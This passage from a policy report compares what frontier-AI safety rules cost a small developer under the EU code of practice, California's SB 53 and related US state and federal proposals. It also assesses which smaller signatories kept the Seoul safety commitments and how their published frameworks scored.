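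The governance concessions are worth more. If the company would otherwise need a full-time risk officer and a full-time auditor, at $300,000 each, the concessions save it 1% of its yearly spending. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret these rules. It takes account of the EU's general principle of proportionality and gives developers a checklist, which a company without a compliance department will probably find more useful than the principle.

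The code's concessions to small firms barely reduce the cost of testing, which is their largest compliance expense. A small firm has to cover the same four risks as a large developer, with equally thorough elicitation and equally qualified people. The AI Office "may provide support or resources" for external evaluation, but the firm has no right to them.

### The "similarly safe" route

A company can avoid some of the work by showing that its model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". It has to show this separately for each risk, so a model could qualify on manipulation but not on cyber offence.

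The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The company must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm, and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Where the company is uncertain, it must leave a wider margin.

If the model qualifies for a given risk, the company doesn't have to use external evaluators for that risk or give outsiders free access after release. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the company also doesn't have to make the six-monthly updates or publish a summary of the model report.

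The reduction in internal testing is less certain. The company still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report. The chapter refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment but never expressly exempts the company from running its own evaluations.

The main difficulty is choosing a reference model. The developer must know enough about the model's architecture, abilities and safeguards. Under the chapter, a company counts as knowing enough about its own models, and about other models if it has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the weights. The reference model must also have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment, with a report submitted to the AI Office.

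The example company has no earlier model of its own, so it would have to use someone else's. An open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, meets the date requirement. The company can download R1 and test it freely, but the weights don't show what was in the training data or how the safeguards were developed, so it would have to argue that it knows enough about the model without that information.

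Even if the company succeeded, its new model would have to be no better than R1 at anything that matters for the risk. In late 2026, few companies would spend millions on a model that was no better than R1 at programming, and programming ability is closely related to cyber offence. The comparison might work for biology if the company had kept virology out of the training data.

A recent open-weight model would be a more useful comparison, but the company could use one only if the AI Office had received a report on it. These reports can be confidential, so the company might not be able to read the report or even know whether it exists.

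The route works much better for a company's later releases. Once the example company has taken one model through the full process, it could release a smaller version, or one with better Portuguese, without new external evaluators. A clearly more capable successor would need the full process again. If the reference model loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another one or do all the work it skipped.

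A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it thoroughly, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This is convenient for small developers, but it is a weak guarantee of safety.

### Who has signed

In an April 2026 copy of the list of signatories, the European Commission names 28 organisations and adds that xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Besides Amazon and OpenAI, the 28 include little-known names such as Accexible, Open Hippo and re-inventa, which might seem to show that small companies can meet the code's requirements.

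The European Commission lets any developer of a general-purpose model sign the code, along with companies that may become developers of one. A company that neither has nor plans to build a systemic-risk model can still sign the safety chapter voluntarily. It is then supposed to name the models to which it will apply the chapter's measures.

The list doesn't show which signatories have a model above 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost certainly do, since they train models at the frontier. Mistral is the clearest case among the smaller developers, because the February 2025 count mentioned earlier includes Mistral Large 2. Cohere, Aleph Alpha and WRITER have also trained language models, but we can't tell from their signatures whether any of these is large enough. For most of the remaining small signatories, there is no public sign that the safety chapter applies to them.

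At most a handful of the signatories are small companies whose experience could show whether the chapter is workable. Mistral's signature is relevant evidence, but its model reports are better.

A small company above the threshold still has good reasons to sign the code. If it signs, the Commission concentrates on whether it follows the code. A company that doesn't sign may have to compare its own methods with the code point by point, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A company with few lawyers would then have extra paperwork on top of largely the same testing. Signatories can also withdraw their signature at any time.

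### Enforcement since August 2026

During the code's first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but a new model gets no such delay.

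The Commission's first step was to request information from more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The AI Office sent the requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office now expects companies to have checked whether their models carry systemic risk and to have their documents ready. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their safety duties.

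The Commission has also prepared for tougher measures. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, governs how developers must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts and how it conducts cases that may end in a fine. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. For an open-weight model, a recall could stop further official downloads but couldn't retrieve copies people already have.

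Fines could take a much larger share of a small company's turnover than of a large one's. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For the example company, 3% of turnover is $150,000, so its maximum is €15 million, more than three times its yearly turnover. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can, however, impose much smaller fines.

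The AI Office is itself fairly small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe puts the number working on AI safety at 40 (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, support these staff.

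Those few dozen people have to examine answers from more than 30 companies, including the world's largest AI developers. The AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. A 60-person company that asks for help with its external evaluation will compete with all this work for the office's time, so it should try to find an evaluator itself before relying on the office.

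## California's SB 53 and the dispute over size thresholds in American law

A small developer has far fewer duties in California than in Europe. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a compute threshold ten times the EU's, and its demanding duties apply only to developers with high revenue. Suppose the example company, whose present model is below the threshold, crossed it by training a successor with seven times the compute and still had $5 million of revenue. It would have to publish a short factual report, disclose serious accidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers, but it wouldn't have to do any testing.

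### How SB 53 sorts companies

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, contains the full text of the statute. Under the statute, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

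| Subject | Frontier developer with up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one on ten set subjects, follow it and review it yearly |
| Report on each new model | Seven basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | The same facts, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same |
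| Risks from using its own models internally | No duty | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Nothing false or misleading about catastrophic risk | The same, and nothing false about following its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and clear notice of their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

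An employee at a lower-tier company could write the model report in an afternoon. The company must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it does not have to discuss the subject. Failing to report an incident is illegal, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers. A lower-tier company's main legal risk is that its own safety staff can sue if it retaliates against them for raising concerns.

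A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's large model appears to stay outside the law. The modified model may well be a frontier model, because the compute used in the original training run counts towards its total. However, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP, and a start-up that adds 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning to a downloaded model doesn't meet that requirement.

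The affiliate rule is also more favorable to start-ups than its European counterpart. California combines revenue only across companies under common control, so if a chip maker buys 30% of a start-up without controlling it, none of the chip maker's revenue counts toward the start-up's total. But a 60-person lab wholly owned by a large corporation is a large developer from its first frontier model.

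### Who is in the lower tier

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies are in the lower tier, or whether there are any. A developer doesn't have to notify California when it passes 10^26 FLOP. The seven facts in its report don't include training compute or revenue, and private companies often don't publish either figure.

The tier was probably close to empty when the law passed. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the compute threshold. The first was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. xAI was then a young company, but its owner, Elon Musk, also controlled SpaceX, which had billions of dollars in revenue. SB 53's affiliate rule would therefore probably have made xAI a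 large developer.

To be in the lower tier, a company must be able to pay for a training run that costs well over $100 million and have less than $500 million in annual sales. Start-ups that raise billions from investors before they sell anything could meet both conditions. A fast-growing company could also stay in the lower tier for a few months after its sales pass $500 million, because the threshold applies to the previous year's revenue. If sales pass that mark in March, the heavier duties begin the following January.

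We therefore can't yet learn much from California about whether small developers can meet frontier standards, because the state has exempted them from the ones that would be hard to meet.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, the 2024 bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, at average cloud prices, regardless of the company's size. A start-up with no revenue would have had the same duties as Google if its model met both conditions.

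Critics expected the threshold to go out of date. They argued that a fixed line could eventually catch routine models while missing smaller ones that reached worrying abilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, July 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53.

SB 53 then shrank on its way through the legislature. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from September 2025, lawmakers made these changes to meet opponents' concerns:

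- They raised the revenue line for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
- They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered, and told the state's technology department to send them yearly recommendations instead.

Anthropic supported the narrower bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, still opposed it.

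The $500 million revenue threshold exempts companies that could probably have afforded the tests. The testing budget worked out earlier came to $1.8 million without a laboratory trial, which is 1.8% of annual revenue for a company earning $100 million and less than 0.4% for one earning $500 million. With a laboratory trial, the shares are 3.6% and 0.7%. Revenue isn't profit, and a framework also requires lawyers and managers, but a company with revenue between $100 million and $500 million that has just paid for a training run of 10^26 FLOP has access to substantial funds.

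In the findings at the start of SB 53, lawmakers say they want to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law.

### New York and Illinois

The definition in the first version of New York's RAISE Act set a floor of $100 million in computing costs and also covered distilled models, which developers train on the output of a larger model. The Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording.

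Removing distilled models from coverage matters for small companies because distillation is one of the cheapest ways for them to get a capable model. It also leaves a regulatory gap if the smaller model retains a dangerous ability from the larger one.

Kodama and Chen, writing before the amendments, found the RAISE Act stricter than SB 53 in requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and to write more detailed frameworks. A 72-hour period can fall entirely within a long weekend, so a company with 60 staff would need somebody on call.

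Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped. Its bill, SB 315, was awaiting the governor's signature in June when Fortune (2026) reported that an independent auditor would review whether developers comply with their own policies. The bill became law in mid-2026 (KPMG, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups.

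MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions as nearly identical. Illinois requires an audit only for large frontier developers, so small developers are exempt. Checking whether a company followed its own framework doesn't test the model, so a large developer with an undemanding framework could pass the audit.

OpenAI endorsed this bill after opposing similar ones. It called the result "reverse federalism", meaning that a few large states in effect set a national standard. Engine adds that rules for the biggest models also affect start-ups that build products on them. That effect is real but indirect, for example if a supplier delays a model or passes on its costs.

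The three laws resemble what large developers were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026, finds that modest proposals that mirrored industry practice became law, while more demanding ones failed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the three states, defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to let developers choose their methods, but it doesn't explain why a company with $400 million in revenue shouldn't need a framework.

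Which developers should be covered is still an open question in California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, lists it among the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The report also says some risks that were hypothetical a year earlier are now documented, since models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities. It comes from people close to the companies concerned, as one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI.

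### What it costs to reach a threshold

A compute threshold is also a price, which we can estimate. If C is the training compute, r the number of useful operations a chip performs per second, and p the price of a chip-hour, then

cost = C × p / (3,600 × r)

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second (r), roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, and costs $2.50 an hour (p). A training run of 10^25 FLOP then takes 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $17 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $174 million.

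The example company's run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP costs $26 million, or 43% of its yearly spending, and needs about 4,800 chips for 90 days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 32,000 chips and almost three years' spending. At today's prices, California's compute threshold therefore excludes most companies of this size even without the revenue threshold.

These figures cover only the final run. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025), Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimate that as much as 90% of a model's cost comes earlier, in research, data work and failed attempts. They argue from this that a start-up should not be treated as "Big Tech" just because it spends a lot on training. But if they are right, a developer that reaches 10^26 FLOP may have spent up to $1.7 billion on its model. The $1.8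 million testing budget would be about 0.1% of that total and 1% of the cost of the final run.

Cheaper computing changes the picture. The table assumes that the price of a FLOP halves every two years.

| Year | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | What $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $17 million | $174 million | 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2028 | $8.7 million | $87 million | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
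| 2030 | $4.3 million | $43 million | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2032 | $2.2 million | $22 million | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2034 | $1.1 million | $11 million | 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

On this assumption, the example company could train a model above California's threshold in 2032 for what it now pays to train one well below it. If prices halved every year, it could do so in less than three years.

The last column shows an advantage of the cost floor in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act. As computing gets cheaper, the floor exempts larger runs without an amendment. In 2026 it would make no difference, because any run above 10^26 FLOP already costs more than $100 million. By 2028 a run just above 10^26 FLOP would cost $87 million and fall outside the law, whereas a FLOP threshold alone would still cover it.

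Better training methods have the opposite effect. Suppose developers need half as much compute each year to reach the same level of ability. After three years, a model as capable as today's 10^26-FLOP models would take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. With cheaper chips as well, its final training run would cost about $8 million instead of $174 million. No state law would cover the model, even though it would be just as able to help with a cyberattack.

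The number of models above 10^26 FLOP is still likely to grow quickly. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It calls the result a compliance tax of risk frameworks, audits and reporting on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. This overstates the burden on small companies under the state laws, since California would require a developer with less than $500 million in revenue to produce only a short report on each model, with no framework.

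### The federal dispute over 10^25

The White House has tried to discourage states from regulating AI. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal funds from states with conflicting laws. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to roll back or narrow laws, but the order didn't stop California, New York or Illinois. In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would make the approach of those last three states national.

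They introduced part of this plan on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), which is based on the sponsors' summary, the bill keeps the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, lets the Commerce Department adjust it by rule, and gives larger developers more duties. Large developers would have to publish a framework, and only the very largest would have to hire government-licensed independent verifiers.

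A small developer would probably notice little change if the bill passed as introduced. The power to adjust the threshold should matter more to it. A future official could raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper, or lower it after an accident with a smaller model, and either change would take far less time than a new act of Congress.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

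Much of the criticism came from people who wanted a stricter bill. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. A small developer would welcome lower prices, but the public would learn very little about its model from a certificate issued by the most lenient evaluator.

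An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Stanciuc reports the company has since promised to rewrite the part on state laws because its wording was "not precise enough".

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the draft would cover too many companies. He asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of his post. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a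 hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

Both articles attribute the complaint about 10^25 to Sacks, and neither quotes the bill's definition, so it is best to treat the figure as his reading of the draft.

If the figure is right, Sacks has a point about the relative burden. At the prices above, the final training run costs $17 million for a 10^25-FLOP model and $1.7 billion for a 10^27-FLOP model. The same $1.8 million testing programme would add 11% to the cost of the smaller run and 0.1% to the cost of the larger one.

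The claim about "most of Silicon Valley" is much harder to defend, because most software start-ups build products on other companies' models and never train one for $17 million. Even in 2034, on the assumption used in the table, a run at 10^25 FLOP would cost $1.1 million, which a start-up that only wants to sell accounting software has no reason to spend. The companies at risk are the far smaller number that train their own large models.

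A start-up's obligations would also depend on the duties attached to the compute line. If Congress combined a 10^25 line with California's revenue test, a small developer above the line would fill in a short form. If it applied the full duties to everyone above the line, the example company would face roughly the same duties it already faces in Europe. These duties determine the cost of compliance, but they have drawn less attention than the dispute over the number.

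### Revenue, compute or capability

#### Revenue thresholds

Appenzeller and Perault want lawmakers to exempt companies with low revenue. Their firm invests in start-ups and would benefit from such an exemption, but the argument should still be judged on its merits. A company knows its revenue, accountants can check it, and a company with high revenue can pay for lawyers and audits.

Training costs are much harder to assign, because several developers may work on one model. If one developer spends $40 million on basic training and another spends $10 million refining the result, it isn't obvious whether the second developer's model cost $10 million or $50 million. Appenzeller and Perault give a more extreme case, a small model that DeepSeek made from its own work and Meta's Llama. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000 and that all the research behind it cost close to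 $1 billion.

They admit that a low revenue threshold would still cover start-ups, and mention a Colorado proposal that set it at $5 million. Some of the alternatives they discuss would exempt too many developers. A Texas proposal set the threshold at $100 billion, which in May 2025, when they were writing, would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Any revenue threshold can miss a dangerous model, because a company can release one without earning anything from it. This is especially likely with open-weight models, since their developers give the main product away. Suppose the example company's successor model, trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, could guide a novice through making a virus. California would require the company to publish the model's release date and supported languages, but nobody would have to check for the dangerous ability before release. Once the weights were public,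 they could not be recalled.

Appenzeller and Perault would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it. That works reasonably well for fraud, where the police can find the offender and a court can compensate the victim, but poorly for a pandemic.

Revenue thresholds may also distort companies' decisions. Brookings reports that some observers worry SB 53's thresholds create a regulatory cliff. The effect of crossing the revenue threshold looks fairly small, since a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million might take on a few million dollars of extra work, which would be an odd reason to turn customers away. Stopping a training run just under the compute threshold, at 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP, is a more tempting way to avoid the law, because the model would be almost as good.

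#### Compute thresholds

A developer can calculate its training compute before it buys any computing time, so it can know by then whether a law with a compute threshold will apply. Such a threshold also treats a start-up and a large company the same if they train equally large models.

But compute is only a proxy for danger. The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, when no model had reached it, and the Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for it. Developers can distil or prune a large model into a smaller one that keeps much of its ability. Reasoning models also do a lot of their computing when they answer a question, and the training total doesn't count that. Two models with the same abilities can therefore fall under different rules.

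Appenzeller and Perault add that work which needs a huge data centre today may one day run on a laptop. For these thresholds, that is still some way off. A laptop performing 5 × 10^13 useful operations per second would take about 63,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. If laptops doubled in speed every two years, it would be about 32 years before one could do this in a year. The more immediate problem is that a company of 60 people can afford to rent a cluster.

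Critics of fixed thresholds often want them to rise with the frontier, so that the law always covers a handful of leading models. This makes sense if a model's danger depends on what other models can do. A model that is no better than one anybody can already download adds little risk, and defenders may by then have stronger tools. But if a certain level of skill in virology is enough to start a pandemic, that level stays dangerous however far the frontier moves. As training becomes more efficient, smaller runs can reach that level every year, so a threshold meant to cover it would have to fall. Rising thresholds suit cyberattacks better, because defenders can use new models to repair software. Vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to improve, so falling thresholds are a better fit for biological risks.

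#### Capability tests

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace fixed size thresholds with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would update. This would tie the rules to the danger the laws are meant to address, so they would cover a small model with dangerous capabilities and exempt a harmless one regardless of how much compute it took to train.

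The developer has to test its model to find out whether the testing requirement applies, and it can do this only after paying for the training run. It also has a reason not to test thoroughly, since a low score could exempt it. Regulators would need their own testers or trusted outsiders to check the result, which is the expensive part for everyone involved.

Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by combining the three measures, using compute to decide who must run a set of standard tests, the test results to decide who needs a full assessment, and revenue to decide who gets help paying. The agent benchmarks and the simulated cyberattack priced earlier cost about $116,000 in computing, less than 0.1% of the cost of a 10^26-FLOP run. Even the full testing budget, at 1% of the cost of such a run, is too small to justify exempting every developer with revenue below $500 million.

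#### California's first review

The first yearly recommendations on California's definitions are due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology says on its page about the review that it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the definition is, whether outsiders can verify it, and what thresholds federal law and international standards use.

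Compute and revenue meet these criteria better than capability tests do, because nobody can know a model's abilities before training it. The present law still has a weakness under these criteria, because outsiders can't verify a private company's compute or revenue if it publishes neither. California could easily fix that by adding both figures, or at least the developer's tier, to the seven facts in the model report.

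## Which smaller companies kept the Seoul safety commitments

The Seoul commitments come closer to a natural experiment than American or EU law does, because companies with fewer than 200 staff and companies with hundreds of thousands made the same promise with the same deadline. American law exempts small developers from the demanding duties, and the documents that companies send to the EU's AI Office are mostly confidential, so they provide little evidence of how small and large companies respond to the same requirement. Most of the small companies that signed the Seoul commitments broke their promise, though two kept it, at least formally. Two of the richest signatories also broke it.

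### What the companies promised

The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company has to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one. If the company can't bring the risk back below the threshold, it must not develop or release the model. It also has to explain whether and how outsiders take part in its assessments.

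The Seoul commitments make no allowance for company size, but they cover only "frontier AI", defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose models have fallen behind can therefore argue that it has nothing to test. That argument is weaker as an excuse for publishing nothing, because the company could have made it in a short document.

Sixteen organisations signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), three days before the Paris summit opened.

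### Who published a framework

The table sorts the twenty signatories by approximate size in early 2025. The groups are rough because many private companies publish neither their headcount nor their revenue. The information on which signatories published a policy comes from METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last checked in December 2025.

| Approximate size | Published a framework for severe risks | Did not |
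|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of staff or more, revenue above $50 billion | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | IBM, Samsung |
| Roughly a thousand staff or more, with high revenue or very large investors | Anthropic, G42, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | None |
| From a few dozen to several hundred staff, revenue below $100 million | Cohere, Magic | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu |
| State research institute | None | Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) |

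Naver and G42 are large companies, though they are often listed among the smaller signatories because their models are less well known. Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and earns billions of dollars a year. G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi with thousands of staff. Only Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, and Magic are useful evidence about small developers. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a catalogue of AI vendors, lists Magic as having 51–200 employees and $465 million of investment, which makes it the closest match to the 60-person example company.

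Magic and Naver published their frameworks in 2024, well before the deadline. Cohere released its own on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft that month and finished it in August.

IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document was what the company had promised. Both companies must have had the money and lawyers to keep their commitments.

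Two of the small companies still had no public framework in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, calls on both Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish one. Mistral has signed the EU code, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that the public can't read. That would satisfy the EU but not the Seoul commitments, which were to publish a framework.

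### Magic and Cohere compared with OpenAI

A company could meet the deadline with almost any document. Cohere (2025) and Magic took nearly opposite approaches. The table compares their policies with version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It uses excerpts that METR collected and the analysis in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

| | Magic | Cohere | OpenAI |
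|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication, possibly biological weapons | Malware, child abuse material, discrimination, insecure code | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Triggers | Concrete, some with numbers | No capability thresholds | Two levels, "High" and "Critical", a few with numbers |
| Who tests | An internal team, every quarter | The staff who build the models, before launch | Internal staff, who report to a safety advisory group |
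| Outside involvement | Experts advise on the tests and on changes to the benchmarks | Security firms try to break in; outside testers may join other exercises | Outside security audits and tests of safeguards at "High"; other testing is optional |
| What happens at a trigger | Stronger safeguards, and a halt to development if they fall short | Staff fix any decline in performance or safety before launch | Safeguards before release at "High", and already during development at "Critical" |

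Magic's triggers are at least as concrete as OpenAI's. One is met if the model cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new software vulnerabilities, or of breaking into critical infrastructure, to a tenth. Another is met if the model gives a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks refers to automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", which is more open to interpretation.

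Precise triggers can be expensive to check, though. Running Magic's undergraduate scenario even once could take three months and $1 million, which is more than half of the example company's testing budget. Magic therefore needs cheaper tests that can stand in for the scenario. In its framework, it promised to develop them before releasing a frontier coding model, so this part of the framework was more a plan for future testing than an account of existing tests.

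Cohere disputed the approach itself, arguing that research on catastrophic risks was immature and that studies of biological risk often did not compare language models with ordinary tools such as the internet. This complaint was reasonable in early 2025, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later gave it some support.

Cohere also argued that its customers are businesses, which control what their employees do with a model. It rated the risk of its model being used to write malware as severe but unlikely, and the risk of discrimination in summaries of job applications as severe and likely. Those priorities are sensible for a company whose models summarise documents inside banks. But some customers run Cohere's models on their own computers, where Cohere can't see what they do, so it depends on them to notice misuse.

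The bigger weakness is Cohere's test for release. The company considers a model safe to launch if evaluations show "no significant regressions" compared with earlier versions. This catches a model that has become more biased or easier to manipulate, but not one that has gained dangerous capabilities. A new version that is far better at hacking still passes if it refuses the same requests as the old one.

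Cohere kept its promise to publish a framework, but the framework doesn't contain the thresholds for severe risks that the Seoul text requires. A lack of staff is unlikely to be the reason, because writing down a few thresholds would have taken less work than what Cohere did. It wrote nineteen pages, had researchers at two outside organisations comment on them, and explained why it disagreed with thresholds.

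### Naver and G42

Under its framework, Naver evaluates its models every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Its board or the board's risk committee makes the final decision. However, the framework sets no capability thresholds, so outsiders can't tell which result would stop a release. It also describes no security measures for model weights.

G42's framework is far more complete. It covers biological threats and cyberattacks, sets out four levels of safeguards, and commits the company to a yearly external audit. A board of four executives oversees the framework: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk, and the general counsel. A company of 60 people probably doesn't have all four. It could copy G42's safeguard levels and audit commitment but would need simpler oversight, such as the single responsible board member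 that the EU code allows.

### How independent graders scored the frameworks

METR lists nine elements that frameworks have in common, such as capability thresholds, protection of the weights and conditions for halting development. Counting how many each company includes gives a crude measure of completeness. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French nonprofit SaferAI, made a much more detailed assessment, scoring each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

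| Company | Elements out of nine (METR) | Score (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

Both small companies score near the bottom, but the differences between companies are modest compared with how far all of them are from 100%. Magic scores five percentage points below Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, but Magic's framework has more of METR's elements than Nvidia's or xAI's. Wealth accounts for little of the difference in scores among the larger companies. Amazon and Microsoft are far bigger than Anthropic and OpenAI, but their scores are only a little over half as high.

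G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score so that readers can check it. Even so, a company advised by the graders was likely to do well on their criteria.

No company comes close to a full score, partly because the standard is aspirational. For example, a company gets full marks for risk tolerance only if it states how likely and how severe a harm it would accept, and none does. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, compared with Anthropic's 34%. The best answers on 16 of the 65 criteria come from companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider frontier developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta).

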